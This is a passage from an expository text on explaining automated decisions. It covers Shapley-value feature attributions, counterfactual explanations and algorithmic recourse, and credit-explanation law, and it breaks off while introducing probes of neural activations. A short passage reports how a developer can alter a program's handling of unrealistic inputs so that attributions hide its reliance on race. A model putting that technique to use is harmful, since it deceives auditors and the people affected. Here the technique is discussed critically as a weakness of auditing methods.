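Changing one input at a time often has no effect. Suppose a program approves only people who are both old and rich. Someone young and poor would still be refused if only their age or only their income changed, just as the forest would still have burned without the lightning or without the match. For more than half of 19,537 people in the census data, changing any single feature had no effect. Datta and colleagues therefore randomise sets of inputs and use Shapley values to divide the joint influence among them, which gives credit to causes that fail the but-for test. If half the population is old, half is rich, and the two are independent, the program approves 25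 per cent of people on average, and youth and poverty each get −0.125 for this refusal.

The results can surprise the people they concern. The income program classified a 23-year-old man from Vietnam as a low earner despite his capital gains of $14,344. The most influential inputs were his marital status, family relationship and education, though he might have suspected his ethnicity or country of origin. The arrests program flagged another man although he had no history of drug use or smoking, and the most influential inputs were his race, age and sex.

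### Inputs that never occur

To get its answer for f(x₁, x₂) = x₁, marginal attribution has to run the program on (1, 0) and (0, 1), which never occur in the data. These are off-distribution inputs, and the result depends heavily on them. Consider three programs that give identical outputs on every real case:

| Program | Marginal credit for (1, 1) | Conditional credit for (1, 1) |
|---|---|---|
| Returns x₁ | 0.5 and 0 | 0.25 and 0.25 |
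| Returns x₂ | 0 and 0.5 | 0.25 and 0.25 |
| Returns the average of x₁ and x₂ | 0.25 and 0.25 | 0.25 and 0.25 |

A supporter of marginal attribution will say that the attributions should differ because these programs work differently, while a critic will say that no applicant could notice the difference.

The critic's case is stronger for complicated programs, whose behaviour on strange inputs may be an accident of training. Taufiq, Blöbaum and Minorics (2023), in *Manifold Restricted Interventional Shapley Values*, point out that a program could be right about every real case and still get misleading attributions because of how it handles unrealistic inputs. A dishonest developer can exploit this. Slack and colleagues showed in 2020 that a program can base its decisions about real people entirely on a sensitive feature such as race, yet receive attributions that give race no credit. The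 developer only has to change how the program treats inputs that don't resemble real people.

Conditional attribution avoids such inputs, but it requires estimating the conditional averages. One method that Aas and colleagues propose weights each training case by how closely it matches the known features, then fills in the omitted features from the highest-weighted cases. This worked well when they conditioned on up to about three features. With more features, it did worse than assuming that the features follow a bell curve or a related distribution.

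In their simulations, SHAP's approximation was accurate when the features were independent but much less accurate when the features were strongly correlated. They warn that it can then give "a completely wrong answer". However, they measured accuracy by the distance from the true *conditional* Shapley values. Their experiments show that marginal averages are a poor estimate of conditional ones, which Janzing and colleagues would accept, but the experiments can't show which of the two we should want.

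Taufiq and colleagues propose a compromise called ManifoldShap. It fixes inputs by intervention, as marginal attribution does, but averages only over combinations that resemble real data. This makes the result less sensitive to correlations than conditional attribution is. In the example of the two equal features, though, the only realistic combinations are (0, 0) and (1, 1), so ManifoldShap also gives each feature 0.25. No method based only on the outputs for these combinations could identify which feature the program uses, because the program that returns x₁ and the one that returns x₂ give the same outputs for both. When two features are perfectly correlated, we can find out from outputs which one a program uses only by running it on unrealistic inputs.

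### Features the program never receives

Marginal attribution gives no credit to a feature that isn't an input. A bank could therefore delete sex from its forms and truthfully report that sex has zero influence, even if the program uses marital status as a proxy for sex. *Auditing Black-box Models for Indirect Influence* (Adler, Falk and colleagues, 2016) presents an audit for cases where a feature affects outcomes through related features. The audit doesn't require knowing how the program works or retraining it.

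Conditional attribution can also give credit to such features. In *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020) trained a linear model on health data from 25,535 people to predict who would die within five years, using age, income, blood pressure and waist circumference as inputs. They then calculated attributions for these inputs and for body mass index, which the model had not received. Marginal attribution gave body mass index no credit, but conditional attribution gave it some because it correlates with the model's inputs. An auditor could likewise calculate conditional attributions for sex or race when a model does not receive them as inputs.

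Such an auditor learns that the program's outputs carry information about sex, but Chen and colleagues note that a simple correlation analysis could also reveal this. She does not learn whether the program uses anything *because* it stands in for sex. Conditional attribution would give sex some credit even if the removals company's program looked only at lifting ability, which hides the distinction between sex and lifting ability that the company would need for its defence.

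The intervention criterion can also find proxies if we apply it to a difference between groups instead of one person's result. Datta and colleagues took as their quantity Q the difference between men's and women's rates of being classified as high earners, and found that marital status had more influence on it than sex did. In the arrests data, a history of drug use correlates with race, but randomising it made the racial disparity in the program's predictions larger, so using this feature had reduced the disparity.

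*Use Privacy in Data-Driven Systems* (2017) defines a proxy using both criteria. The definition applies to parts of a program, such as a step that combines several inputs into a score. To count as a proxy for a protected feature, the step's result must be associated with that feature and influence the program's output. The paper measures influence as the probability that the output would change if we replaced the step's result with its result for another person chosen at random. The definition therefore excludes correlates that the program ignores and influential inputs that aren't associated with the protected feature. Lifting ability would still count as a proxy for sex if the association were strong enough, so whether using it is justified is a separate question.

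### Loans and leukaemia genes

Chen and colleagues argue that the choice of version depends on what we want to learn. We should use the marginal version to understand a particular program, since attributions should then be "true to the model", and the conditional version to learn about the world, since they should then be "true to the data". They give an experiment for each case.

In the first, they trained a logistic regression on data from LendingClub, a lending website, to predict whether borrowers would default. For each applicant they ranked the features by attribution, then set the highest-ranked feature to its average value, then the next, up to ten features. Following the marginal ranking reduced the predicted risk much faster than following the conditional one.

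The result was almost bound to come out this way. For a linear model, the marginal attribution of feature i is

φᵢ = βᵢ × (xᵢ − μᵢ)

where βᵢ is the feature's weight in the model and μᵢ is its average. Logistic regression is linear in the logarithm of the odds, which is what they measured, so setting a feature to its average reduces the prediction by exactly its marginal attribution. Still, this illustrates what marginal attribution is good for. It tells us how the program would respond to a different form, though not whether the applicant could bring about such a change in real life.

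The second experiment used activity measurements for 1,000 genes in patients with leukaemia. Chen and colleagues picked 40 genes at random and simulated a drug response by adding up their activity and some noise. They then trained a Lasso model, a linear model that tends to pick one feature from a correlated group and ignore the others, and ranked the genes by average attribution, using both marginal and conditional methods. Wherever the list was cut off, the conditional ranking included more of the 40 genes. The model can ignore one of these genes when a correlated gene predicts the response equally well. Conditional attribution still gives the ignored gene a share of the credit, whereas marginal attribution gives it none.

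This shows that conditional attribution can help biologists decide which genes to test next, but not that it identifies causes. It spreads credit to any gene that correlates with a useful one, whether or not that gene affects the response. The simulation also contained no effects of the drug response, such as genes that become more active after treatment, which would have received credit without causing the response. Chen and colleagues also found that marginal attribution spread the credit when they replaced the Lasso with an elastic net, a model that shares weight among correlated features, so a biologist could change the model and keep the intervention criterion.

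Purpose clearly matters, and Chen and colleagues think that most applications of explainable AI call for being true to the model. But the name "true to the data" can mislead readers into thinking that attributions are true to the causes in the world. Sarpong and Commey stress that most attributions are associations, and become causal only under assumptions that researchers rarely state. They recommend that anyone who publishes attributions also report how they filled in the omitted features.

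### Tracing influence through the world

A third group of methods uses a graph of the causal relations between features in the world. In *Causal Shapley Values*, Heskes, Claassen and colleagues (2020) accept that we should fix features by intervention but reject the separation between real features and inputs. They define the value of a set of features S as v(S) = E[f(X) | do(X_S = x_S)], where the intervention happens in the world. If income affects where people live, fixing someone's income changes which neighbourhoods they are likely to live in, but fixing their neighbourhood doesn't change their likely income.

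In one of their examples, a program predicts how many bikes people will rent from the season and the temperature, but it actually uses only the temperature. Two days both reach 13 degrees, one in autumn and one in winter. Suppose that the yearly average is 12 degrees, that a typical autumn day reaches 14 and a typical winter day 4, and that the program predicts 100 more rentals for each extra degree. (These figures are invented.) On both days the prediction is 100 rentals above average, and the methods divide this as follows:

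| | Autumn: season | Autumn: temperature | Winter: season | Winter: temperature |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marginal | 0 | +100 | 0 | +100 |
| Conditional | +100 | 0 | −400 | +500 |
| Causal | +100 | 0 | −400 | +500 |
| Asymmetric causal | +200 | −100 | −800 | +900 |

Heskes and colleagues object that marginal attribution explains both days in the same way, although 13 degrees is mild for winter and cool for autumn. They argue that people explain an event by comparing it with what is normal, which depends on the season. The causal method averages over both orders of adding the features, season first and temperature first. The asymmetric method, which uses an idea from Frye and colleagues, allows only orders in which causes come before their effects, so it gives the season full credit for its influence through the temperature.

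The causal and conditional methods agree here because the season affects the temperature. They disagree when the feature the program ignores is an effect of the one it uses. Suppose a program receives the season and the temperature but uses only the season to predict how full a hotel will be. Conditional attribution still gives the temperature part of the credit because it carries information about the season, while causal attribution gives it none because heating the air would not change the season. The methods also disagree in this way when two features correlate because of a common cause and the program uses only one of them.

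These methods estimate what would happen to the program's output if something in the world changed and the program then read the new values, a question Janzing and colleagues set aside. In the bike example, the season is a total but not a direct cause of the output. Editing the season on the input form would not change the output, so someone testing the software should prefer the marginal answer. Someone who wants to know what led to today's prediction could reasonably prefer the causal answer, but only if the graph is right, which often can't be established from the data alone.

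Another drawback of the asymmetric method is that the assumed causal order can change how much credit each feature gets, even when neither feature influences the other. Suppose a program returns 1 if exactly one of two independent yes-or-no features is present, and each feature is present half the time. Knowing either feature alone leaves the average output at 0.5, so whichever feature comes second gets the whole difference. When the output is 1, averaging over both orders gives each feature 0.25. If we instead assume that x₁ comes before x₂ in the causal order but doesn't influence it, the asymmetric method gives x₁ nothing and x₂ 0.5.

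*Feature Attribution in Directed Acyclic Graphs Using Edge Intervention* (Sun, Liu and colleagues, June 2026) proposes DAG-SHAP, which gives credit to the arrows in the graph and then adds up the credit of the arrows leaving each feature. Suppose x₁ is a random number between 0 and 1, x₂ is x₁ plus another such number, and a program returns the larger of x₁ and x₂. For the input (1, 2), it returns 2. Half of x₂'s value comes from x₁, but a method that fixes x₂ as a whole credits x₂ with all of it in some of the orders in which features can be fixed. DAG-SHAP requires the arrow from x₁ to x₂ to come before the arrow from x₂ to the output, so x₁ receives credit for its contribution to x₂.

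Sun and colleagues calculate that DAG-SHAP gives 1.5 to x₁ and 0.5 to x₂, while the causal method of Heskes and colleagues gives them 0.75 and 1.25. They measure the output from 0, although the definition of DAG-SHAP starts from the average output, which is 1 here. If we start from 1 instead, DAG-SHAP gives each feature 0.5, and the causal method gives 0.25 to x₁ and 0.75 to x₂. The equal division makes sense, because x₁ and the independent part of x₂ are each 0.5 above their averages. But it doesn't support the claim that x₁ should get more credit than x₂.

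Sun and colleagues also compare eight methods by four properties and find that only DAG-SHAP has them all. One property requires attributions to add up to the difference from the baseline. The other three concern causal influence, and one of these requires that a feature get credit for its independent contribution. Marginal attribution fails the test of causality because it ignores the causal arrows between features, but someone who wants to explain only the program would not count that as a failure.

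### Retraining the program

Even someone who has settled on a version may get a different answer after training the program again. Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026), in *The Attribution Impossibility*, proved in May 2026 that when features are collinear, meaning strongly correlated with one another, no ranking of features by overall importance can be

- faithful, in that it reflects the model it describes,
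- stable, in that it stays the same when someone retrains the model, and
- complete, in that it ranks every pair of features.

When two features carry nearly the same information, training can produce one good model that relies more on the first and another that relies more on the second. A faithful and complete ranking must put the features in opposite orders for these two models, so it isn't stable. For example, if x₁ and x₂ are always equal, a program that returns x₁ is as accurate as one that returns x₂, and training could produce either. Marginal attribution correctly gives all the credit to the feature each program uses, so its ranking reverses between the programs. Conditional attribution splits the credit equally in both.

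Caraker and colleagues checked the proof in Lean, a program for verifying mathematics. They also found the instability in 68 per cent of 77 public datasets. If two features play interchangeable roles, retraining with a different random seed can reverse their order of importance half the time. In a model of credit risk, for example, income might be the most important feature in about half of 20 training runs and the ratio of debt to income in the others.

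How lopsided a single model is depends on its type. For gradient boosting, which builds a model from many small decision trees, they derive that the favoured feature's importance exceeds the other's by a factor of

1 / (1 − ρ²)

where ρ is the correlation between the two. At a correlation of 0.8, that is about 2.8. A Lasso model may ignore one of the features altogether. Random forests, which average many independently trained trees, come closer to treating the features equally as the number of trees grows.

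Their remedy, DASH, averages the attributions from many separately trained models. With at least 25 models, fewer than 1 per cent of comparisons reverse, but interchangeable features are tied, so the ranking is no longer complete. Conditional attribution doesn't help to rank such features if their causal effects are equal.

The theorem is about overall rankings across retrained models, so it doesn't show that attributions for one decision by one program are wrong. If a bank's program relied on income when it refused an applicant, income explains the refusal even if another training run would have produced a program that relied on debt. But an auditor who wants to know whether the bank's *method* of building programs leads to the use of a proxy should not rely on a single run, since a different random seed might reverse the finding.

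### A test with fraud analysts

*Rethinking XAI Evaluation* (Oliveira e Silva, Jesus and colleagues, April 2026) examines a separate question, whether the choice of version matters to the people who read attributions. In the study, 37 people, including professional fraud analysts, carried out 3,735 reviews of individual cases from four public datasets and a private one of real financial transactions. In each review, the participant saw attributions from one of eight versions of the Shapley value, or no explanation, and decided whether the case was risky.

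The next table gives odds ratios. For accuracy and confidence, a ratio of 1 means no difference from having no explanation. A ratio of 1 for clarity means no difference from the average of all the explanations. The joint-marginal version fills in each omitted feature separately, which also breaks the correlations among the omitted features.

| | Accuracy | Confidence | Clarity |
|---|---|---|---|
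| Marginal | 0.76 | 1.11 | 1.18 |
| Joint-marginal | 1.19 | 1.20 | 1.52 |
| Conditional | 0.99 | 1.58 | 1.23 |

None of the eight versions reliably improved accuracy, and the differences in that column could be due to chance. Conditional attribution and two other versions made people more confident, and participants found joint-marginal attributions the clearest. Oliveira e Silva and colleagues warn that explanations may encourage people to rely on a program without helping them decide better. They also found that standard automatic measures of an explanation's quality did not predict how clear people found it or how confident it made them. They left out methods that use a causal graph because these need assumptions or extra models that are often impractical in fast commercial systems.

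The study is good evidence that a better-justified attribution need not lead to better decisions. It is weaker evidence about which version correctly explains the program, because participants judged whether a case was risky, not what the program would do if an entry changed. An analyst could know exactly which entries the program had used and still be no better at spotting fraud.

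## Explaining a decision by the change that would reverse it

Feature attributions divide a model's output among its inputs, such as the entries on a loan application. A rejected applicant may care less about that division than about what a successful application would have looked like. A counterfactual explanation describes such an application by giving a change to the entries that would have reversed the decision.

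### The nearest successful application

In *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017) proposed explaining an automated decision by describing a change that would have reversed it. A bank might tell an applicant that it refused her a loan because her income was £30,000, and that she would have got the loan with an income of £45,000. They wanted explanations to help people understand a decision, find grounds to contest it, and learn how to get a better result next time. They thought an explanation could do all this without describing how the program works internally.

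In general, a counterfactual explanation names some of the inputs, gives their actual values and some alternative values, and states what the program would have returned with the alternative values if every other input had stayed the same. Many such changes can reverse a decision, so Wachter and colleagues look for the smallest. If x is the actual input and y′ is the output the person wanted, they search for the input x′ that minimises

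λ × (f(x′) − y′)² + d(x, x′)

The first term is large when the program's output for x′ is far from y′, and the second is large when x′ is far from x. The number λ sets the balance between them, and the search raises λ until the output is close enough to y′. The search resembles training, except that it adjusts the input rather than the program's weights.

The result depends on how we measure distance. Wachter and colleagues suggest

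d(x, x′) = the sum, over every feature k, of |xₖ − x′ₖ| / MADₖ

where MADₖ, the median absolute deviation, is the typical distance between people's values of feature k and the median value. A given change therefore counts for less in a feature that varies widely. This measure also tends to leave most features untouched, which keeps the explanation short.

They tried several distance measures on a small neural network that predicted law students' first-year grades from their race, earlier grade average and entrance exam score. With ordinary squared distances, and race restricted to the two values in the data, the search produced an earlier grade average of 8.4 for one student and −1.6 for another. With the measure above, it changed the exam score but not the earlier grade average, and for the black students it also changed race. One of them had scored 28 in the exam, and the network would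 have predicted an average grade for this student if the score had been 33.5 and the race entry had been "white".

These explanations apply the intervention criterion to the program's inputs and the but-for test to a single decision. If either of two entries alone would have been enough for a refusal, the explanation has to describe a change to both.

Wachter and colleagues leave out any causal model of the world, partly because such models are hard to build and harder to explain to the public. They also point out that people can use counterfactual explanations to check their data for mistakes. This use is a good reason to hold the other entries fixed, since correcting a mistyped income doesn't change anything else on the form.

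### Causes that the smallest change leaves out

If a counterfactual explanation changes someone's race, the decision depended on race. Wachter and colleagues warn that an explanation that leaves race unchanged is no evidence that race was irrelevant, because it reveals only some of the inputs on which the decision depended.

Baron is more favourable to counterfactual methods than Karimi suggests by listing him among the critics who think they lack a causal grounding. He applies Woodward's definition of a direct cause to the program, so that an input is a cause if changing it alone could change the output. By this definition, every accurate counterfactual explanation gives true causal information, since it describes a change to the inputs that changes the output. When several inputs have to change together, Baron treats the group as a single variable and calls its members parts of a cause.

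These explanations don't guarantee a complete list of causes. Suppose a program would have approved Alex's loan if his income had been slightly higher, or if his race had been different. A bank that wanted to hide the second fact could choose a distance measure that treats any change of race as enormous. Alex would then hear only about his income, which is a real cause but gives him no grounds to contest the decision. Methods that exclude features people can't change also leave out race, even when no one means to hide it. Baron therefore recommends giving people a complete list of causes, so they can understand and contest the decision, and a separate list of practical changes.

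Baron recognises that the complete list may be impossible to compute. With 30 yes-or-no inputs, there are more than a billion possible combinations. His treatment of groups also counts irrelevant inputs as parts of causes. If a higher income alone would reverse the decision, so would a higher income together with a new address, and the address would count as part of a cause even if the program ignores it. Halpern's minimality condition would exclude the address. Searching for the smallest change would also exclude it, because changing the address as well always makes the change larger.

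### A salary on the form and a salary in the world

An explanation can be accurate about the program and still be poor advice. Karimi, Schölkopf and Valera (2020), in *Algorithmic Recourse*, give the example of a program that approves a loan if

salary + 5 × savings ≥ 225,000

An applicant earns $75,000 and has $25,000 in savings, so his total is 200,000, which is 25,000 below the threshold. He would reach it if the savings entry alone rose to $30,000 or the salary entry alone rose to $100,000.

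But in this example people save 30 per cent of their salary, give or take a personal amount u:

savings = 0.3 × salary + u

If the applicant found a better-paid job, his savings would grow too. To work out what he would need to earn, Karimi and colleagues use Pearl's three-step method for counterfactuals:

1. **Abduction.** Infer the background conditions from what actually happened. Here u = 25,000 − 0.3 × 75,000 = 2,500.
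2. **Action.** Set the salary to a new value, say 85,000, in place of whatever normally determines it.
3. **Prediction.** Recalculate everything else, keeping u as it was. His savings become 0.3 × 85,000 + 2,500 = 28,000, and his total is 85,000 + 5 × 28,000 = 225,000.

Each extra dollar of salary adds one dollar directly and 5 × 0.3 = 1.5 through savings, so a raise of $10,000, to $85,000, is exactly enough to close the gap of $25,000. An applicant who had been told he needed $100,000 might turn down a job that would have got him the loan. But the calculation ignores how long savings take to catch up with a raise, so the new salary won't be enough on the day he starts work.

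Ignoring the effects of a change can also produce advice that fails altogether. In another of their examples, a team wants a program to predict a higher yield for its rice, and a counterfactual explanation suggests moving the paddy uphill. If the air cools by one degree with every hundred metres of altitude, the lower temperature may cancel the benefit of the move.

Karimi and colleagues look for the set of interventions that takes the least effort, rather than the smallest change to the input. They tested this on German credit data, using the case of a 32-year-old man who wanted to borrow $1,938 and whom the program had classified as risky. Under the older method, he would have had to wait six years. Under theirs, he would have had to wait one year and borrow $800 less, which by their measure took 42 per cent less effort. If the causal model is true, their method never requires more effort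 than the older one, because it can choose the same actions. In practice they had to assume a causal graph for the credit data and estimate its equations by linear regression, so the reduction in effort depends on how accurate that model is.

Their approach also distinguishes features that a person can change directly from those that change only as a result of something else. An applicant can't directly change his credit score, for example, but paying off debts can raise it. A search that rules out direct changes to the score must still let it change when he changes something else.

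### What has to stay as it is

An applicant who hears that $85,000 is enough might conclude that his savings no longer matter, and spend them. Beckers (2022), in *Causal Explanations and XAI*, uses this problem to distinguish three readings of "if your salary had been higher":

- Every other feature stays at its actual value. This gives the answer 100,000.
- Every other feature responds as it normally would. This gives 85,000.
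- Some chosen features stay at their actual values and the rest respond, as in the modified definition of an actual cause.

Beckers argues that an explanation should state which features it holds fixed and which ones nobody must interfere with. The bank could say that $85,000 would be enough provided that the applicant goes on saving as he does now. (Beckers writes the rule so that the total has to *exceed* 225,000, in which case both salaries would need to be slightly higher.)

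He also adds a feature that predicts approval without causing it. Everyone with more than $1,000,000 in savings rents a safety deposit box at the bank, and nobody else does. Every applicant with a box therefore gets a loan, and a program could learn to rely on this. By the statistical criterion, having a box perfectly explains an approval, but it would be absurd to advise someone to rent a box to get a loan.

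Some decisions have no useful counterfactual explanation, and for these Beckers turns to actual causes. An applicant approved for a loan might have a salary of $250,000 and savings of $125,000, either of which would have been enough alone. Her approval therefore doesn't depend on her salary. Beckers looks for a minimal set of facts that was sufficient for the outcome. A fact in that set is an actual cause, compared with some alternative, if the alternative would not have served at least as well. Her salary of $250,000 rather than $200,000 is an actual cause, because $200,000 would not have been sufficient by itself. This is useful if she is thinking of changing jobs, because at $200,000 she could no longer spend all her savings and still get the loan.

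Actual causes can also reveal discrimination that the but-for test misses. Suppose two people screen job applications, and either can reject a candidate. Billy rejects everyone who is religious and Cindy rejects everyone who isn't. A religious candidate's rejection doesn't depend on her religion, because if she had not been religious, Cindy would have rejected her. Yet Billy rejected her for being religious, and on Beckers's definition her religion is an actual cause of her rejection. It is also an actual cause on the modified definition, because if we hold fixed that Cindy did not reject her and suppose that she isn't religious, nobody rejects her. A counterfactual explanation that lets Cindy's decision change with the candidate's religion would never mention religion.

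Beckers assumes that we know the causal model perfectly and that it involves no chance. He proves that if no input affects any other, his different notions of cause coincide, and so do the different readings of a counterfactual. The distinctions therefore matter only when some inputs affect others, and in those cases we need causal knowledge that a bank may not have.

### Keeping the laws and changing the circumstances

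All of these methods imagine that something overrides a feature's normal cause. *Backtracking Counterfactuals* (von Kügelgen, Mohamed and Beckers, 2022) develops the alternative that Lewis ruled out, in which the causal laws always hold and the background conditions differ instead.

A firing squad illustrates the difference between intervening and backtracking in counterfactual reasoning. A court orders an execution, the captain signals, two riflemen shoot, and the prisoner dies. Suppose we ask what would have happened if the first rifleman hadn't shot. If we intervene, we imagine he disobeyed or his rifle jammed, and the second rifleman still kills the prisoner. If we backtrack, we reason that he would have held his fire only if the captain hadn't signalled, which would mean the court hadn't given the order. In that case, neither rifleman shoots and the prisoner lives.

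Psychologists have found that people sometimes backtrack, reasoning from an imagined event to how its causes would have differed, and sometimes do not. In a 2013 study by Gerstenberg and colleagues, participants were more likely to backtrack when asked about the causes of an imagined event, and mostly did not when asked about its effects.

Backtracking usually allows many answers, since different background conditions could have led to the same event. Von Kügelgen and colleagues therefore assign each alternative set of background conditions a probability given the actual ones, typically higher for closer alternatives. On their account, the actual input x *rather than* x′ explains why the program returned one output rather than another if x′ is the input that would have been most likely had the program returned the other output.

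We can apply this to the applicant with $75,000 and $25,000. His background conditions are his salary, which has no causes in the model, and his personal amount u. To be approved, he would have needed a different salary, a different u, or both. The last two rows of the table show the most likely approved application under two measures of closeness, assuming that larger shifts are less likely according to a bell curve. Under one measure, the size of a shift is relative to how much that quantity varies among Karimi and colleagues' simulated applicants, whose salaries vary far more than their personal amounts. Under the other, a one-dollar shift in salary and a one-dollar shift in u are equally large.

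| | Salary | Savings |
|---|---|---|
| The actual application | 75,000 | 25,000 |
| Only the salary entry changes | 100,000 | 25,000 |
| Only the savings entry changes | 75,000 | 30,000 |
| Salary rises and savings follow | 85,000 | 28,000 |
| Backtracking, relative to normal variation | about 84,760 | about 28,050 |
| Backtracking, dollar for dollar | 77,000 | 29,600 |

Every row except the first just reaches 225,000. The first backtracking answer is close to the interventional one, because a different salary is a much more likely explanation of an approval than an unusual saving habit. The second mostly changes the saving habit. Both backtracking answers describe an applicant like this one who would have been approved, not a plan of action.

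Backtracking has two advantages for diagnosing a decision. The imagined applicant obeys the same causal laws as real ones, which avoids the impossible combinations of features that can mislead other methods. It also isn't necessary to say what intervening on race would mean. *Deep Backtracking Counterfactuals for Causally Compliant Explanations* (2023) applies the idea to models with hidden variables and looks for small changes in those variables that account for the imagined difference.

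But backtracking weakens the criterion of relevance. Suppose the loan form also asks how much tax the applicant paid, and the program doesn't use it. In the most likely approved application, both his salary and his tax are higher. Von Kügelgen and colleagues suggest citing the few features that are very likely to have been different, which could include tax. Conditional attribution credits unused features for the same reason.

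Backtracking counterfactuals don't always distinguish cause from effect, either. Von Kügelgen and colleagues prove that two causal models support the same backtracking counterfactuals if the same background conditions always lead to the same values in both. If X and Y are always equal, the backtracking counterfactuals are the same whether X causes Y, Y causes X, or something else causes both. As with statistical relevance, the length of a shadow would then explain the height of the flagpole. Von Kügelgen and colleagues accept this and propose backtracking for diagnosis, alongside interventions. *Causality Without Causal Models* (2025) gives a definition of causation that can allow or forbid backtracking, depending on which variables one holds fixed.

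### Getting accepted without getting better

Even correct advice about how to be approved may not make the applicant more likely to repay. The man who needs $5,000 more in savings could borrow it from his family for a week. König, Freiesleben and Grosse-Wentrup (2022), in *Improvement-Focused Causal Recourse (ICR)*, distinguish acceptance, a change in the program's decision, from improvement, a change in the outcome the program is meant to predict.

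In their example, a hospital uses a program to predict from symptoms and other information which visitors have Covid, and turns away anyone predicted to have it. Someone with a cough could take cough drops and get in. Symptoms are a cause of the program's decision, so both a counterfactual explanation and Karimi and colleagues' method might recommend cough drops. But suppressing a cough doesn't cure an infection, whereas vaccination lowers the risk of having one.

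König and colleagues therefore search for the least costly action a that makes improvement likely enough:

P(good outcome after do(a), given the person's features before) ≥ a chosen threshold

Only causes of the outcome can appear in the recommendation. If we know the full equations, we can use everything about the person, including symptoms. If we know only the causal graph, we can still estimate the effect for a group of similar people, provided there are no hidden common causes. We have to define the group by features that the action doesn't affect. For vaccination, that could include where people live, but not their symptoms.

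König and colleagues give a practical argument for requiring improvement. A hospital that promised to admit anyone who followed its advice about cough drops would commit itself to wrong decisions. If it made no promise, it could retrain the program and might then turn away people who had followed the advice. But any accurate program will tend to detect a real improvement. They don't claim that gaming a program is always wrong, since some programs perform morally questionable tasks.

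They also distinguish recourse from contesting a decision, because contesting requires an explanation that accurately describes how the program decided. A visitor whose cough comes from an allergy needs to know that the program relied on the cough, even though treating the cough would not change whether she has Covid.

*Performative Validity of Recourse Explanations* (2025) examines what happens when a program is retrained on people who have followed its recommendations. Retraining can make the recommendations invalid because of features that are effects of the outcome, as symptoms are effects of an infection. Under the paper's assumptions, retraining doesn't invalidate recommendations that neither depend on such features nor change them.

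Avasarala, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *The Role of Causality in Algorithmic Recourse*, design the program and its recommendations together. In their model, a lender scores each applicant by a weighted sum of features, then recommends the action that raises the score most after subtracting a penalty for the burden of acting. Some actions raise the applicant's true ability to repay, while others, such as opening dummy credit card accounts, raise only the score. The lender retrains the program on data from people who have acted, issues new recommendations and repeats the process. Avasarala and colleagues prove that this process converges if people's responses are weak enough relative to the penalty. In their experiments with credit data, programs that accounted for causal effects gave people less reason to manipulate features that don't affect repayment.

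The proof covers a simple case in which the score is a weighted sum and everyone has the same costs, so the best action is the same for every applicant. In real life, recourse usually has to be tailored to the applicant's circumstances.

### What the law asks for

Legislators and courts have had to decide what an explanation must contain, though they haven't done so in the language of causal models. Under Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act in the United States, an applicant who is refused credit is entitled to the specific principal reasons. The official commentary on the regulation describes two ways for a lender with a credit scoring system to select them. The lender can pick the factors on which the applicant's score fell furthest below

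- the average for applicants whose total score was at or slightly above the pass mark, or
- the average for all applicants.

Other methods are acceptable if they produce substantially similar results, and listing more than four reasons is unlikely to help the applicant.

The choice of comparison group can affect which reason ranks first. Karimi and colleagues' simulated applicants have an average salary of $100,000, which contributes 100,000 points, and average savings of $30,000, which contribute 150,000. The applicant in their example has 75,000 points for salary and 125,000 for savings, so he is 25,000 short on each and the two reasons tie. Simulated applicants who only just pass have salaries of roughly $90,000 and savings of roughly $27,000. Compared with them, he is about 15,000 points short on salary and 10,000 on savings, so salary ranks first.

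When a score is a sum of separate factors, comparing the applicant with all applicants gives the same numbers as marginal attribution, so using this comparison implies applying the intervention criterion to the program. Comparing him with those who just pass is closer to a counterfactual explanation, since it shows how he differs from people who were approved. The commentary doesn't specify a method for neural networks, which don't score each factor separately.

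The regulation is more definite about which factors can be given as reasons. They must be factors that the system actually scored. This excludes correlates the program never received, even if conditional attribution would give them credit. A lender must disclose a factor such as the age of the applicant's car even if its connection with creditworthiness is unclear. The lender need not say how or why the factor counted against the applicant, so "length of residence" is enough. The regulation therefore requires reasons for the decision, but it does not require the lender to explain why the applicant might default or to advise the applicant on what to do next.

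Wachter and colleagues argued in 2017 that the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) contained no binding right to an explanation. The EU Court of Justice took a different view in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (C-203/22) in February 2025. A mobile phone operator had refused a woman a contract costing €10 a month because an automated assessment found her creditworthiness insufficient. The court held that Article 15(1)(h) of the GDPR entitled her to an explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to her personal data. A complex formula or a detailed description of every step would not be enough, because neither would be concise and intelligible.

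The court suggested that it could be enough to tell her how far a variation in her data would have led to a different result. This is close to the counterfactual explanation Wachter and colleagues had proposed. Such an explanation concerns the data, so for the loan applicant the natural answer is the 100,000 on the form, not the 85,000 in the world. But the court offered this kind of explanation as one possibility and did not say which variations matter or how to choose among them. The phrase "actually applied" seems to rule out an explanation that cites features the program never used.

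Article 86 of the EU's AI Act lets people ask for a clear and meaningful explanation of a decision that an organisation bases on the output of certain high-risk systems, including those that assess creditworthiness. The decision must significantly affect them, and they must believe that it harms their health, safety or fundamental rights. The right applies only where other EU law doesn't already provide it. Under the timetable adopted in 2024, Article 86 has applied since 2 August 2026. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed postponing the rules that determine which systems are high-risk, until December 2027 at the latest for uses such as credit scoring. The proposal did not list Article 86 itself, but if the right applies before those rules do, it is unclear which decisions it covers in the meantime.

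The explanation must cover the role of the AI system in the decision-making procedure and the main elements of the decision. Neither phrase specifies a criterion. "Main" implies that the elements are ranked, but the ranking could come from an attribution, a counterfactual explanation or a loan officer's own account. "Role" is ambiguous in cases of overdetermination. Suppose a loan officer refuses an application because the program gave it a poor score, but would otherwise have read the file and refused it anyway. By the but-for test, the program made no difference to the refusal. By the modified definition of an actual cause, it did make a difference if we hold fixed that the officer never read the file.

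## What can be read from a network and what the network uses

Attributions and counterfactual explanations come from changing a program's inputs and recording its outputs. Anyone with access to the network can also look at what happens in between. Each layer of a neural network turns the numbers it receives into a new list of numbers, called its activations, and passes them to the next layer. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to work out from these activations how a network gets from its input to its output.

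Suppose a language model has to continue "The keys to the cabinet". A good model will continue with "are" instead of "is", although the nearest noun is singular. Suppose also that its sixth-layer activations differ between sentences with singular subjects and sentences with plural ones. We want to know whether that difference explains why the model produces "are".

### Probes

Researchers usually find such differences with a probe, a small classifier that often calculates a weighted sum of the activations. They run the model on thousands of sentences, save the activations from one layer, and train the probe to predict from them whether the subject is singular or plural. Then they test the probe on new sentences. If it is right 95 per cent of the time when guessing would be right 50 per cent of the time, the subject's number is decodable from that layer.

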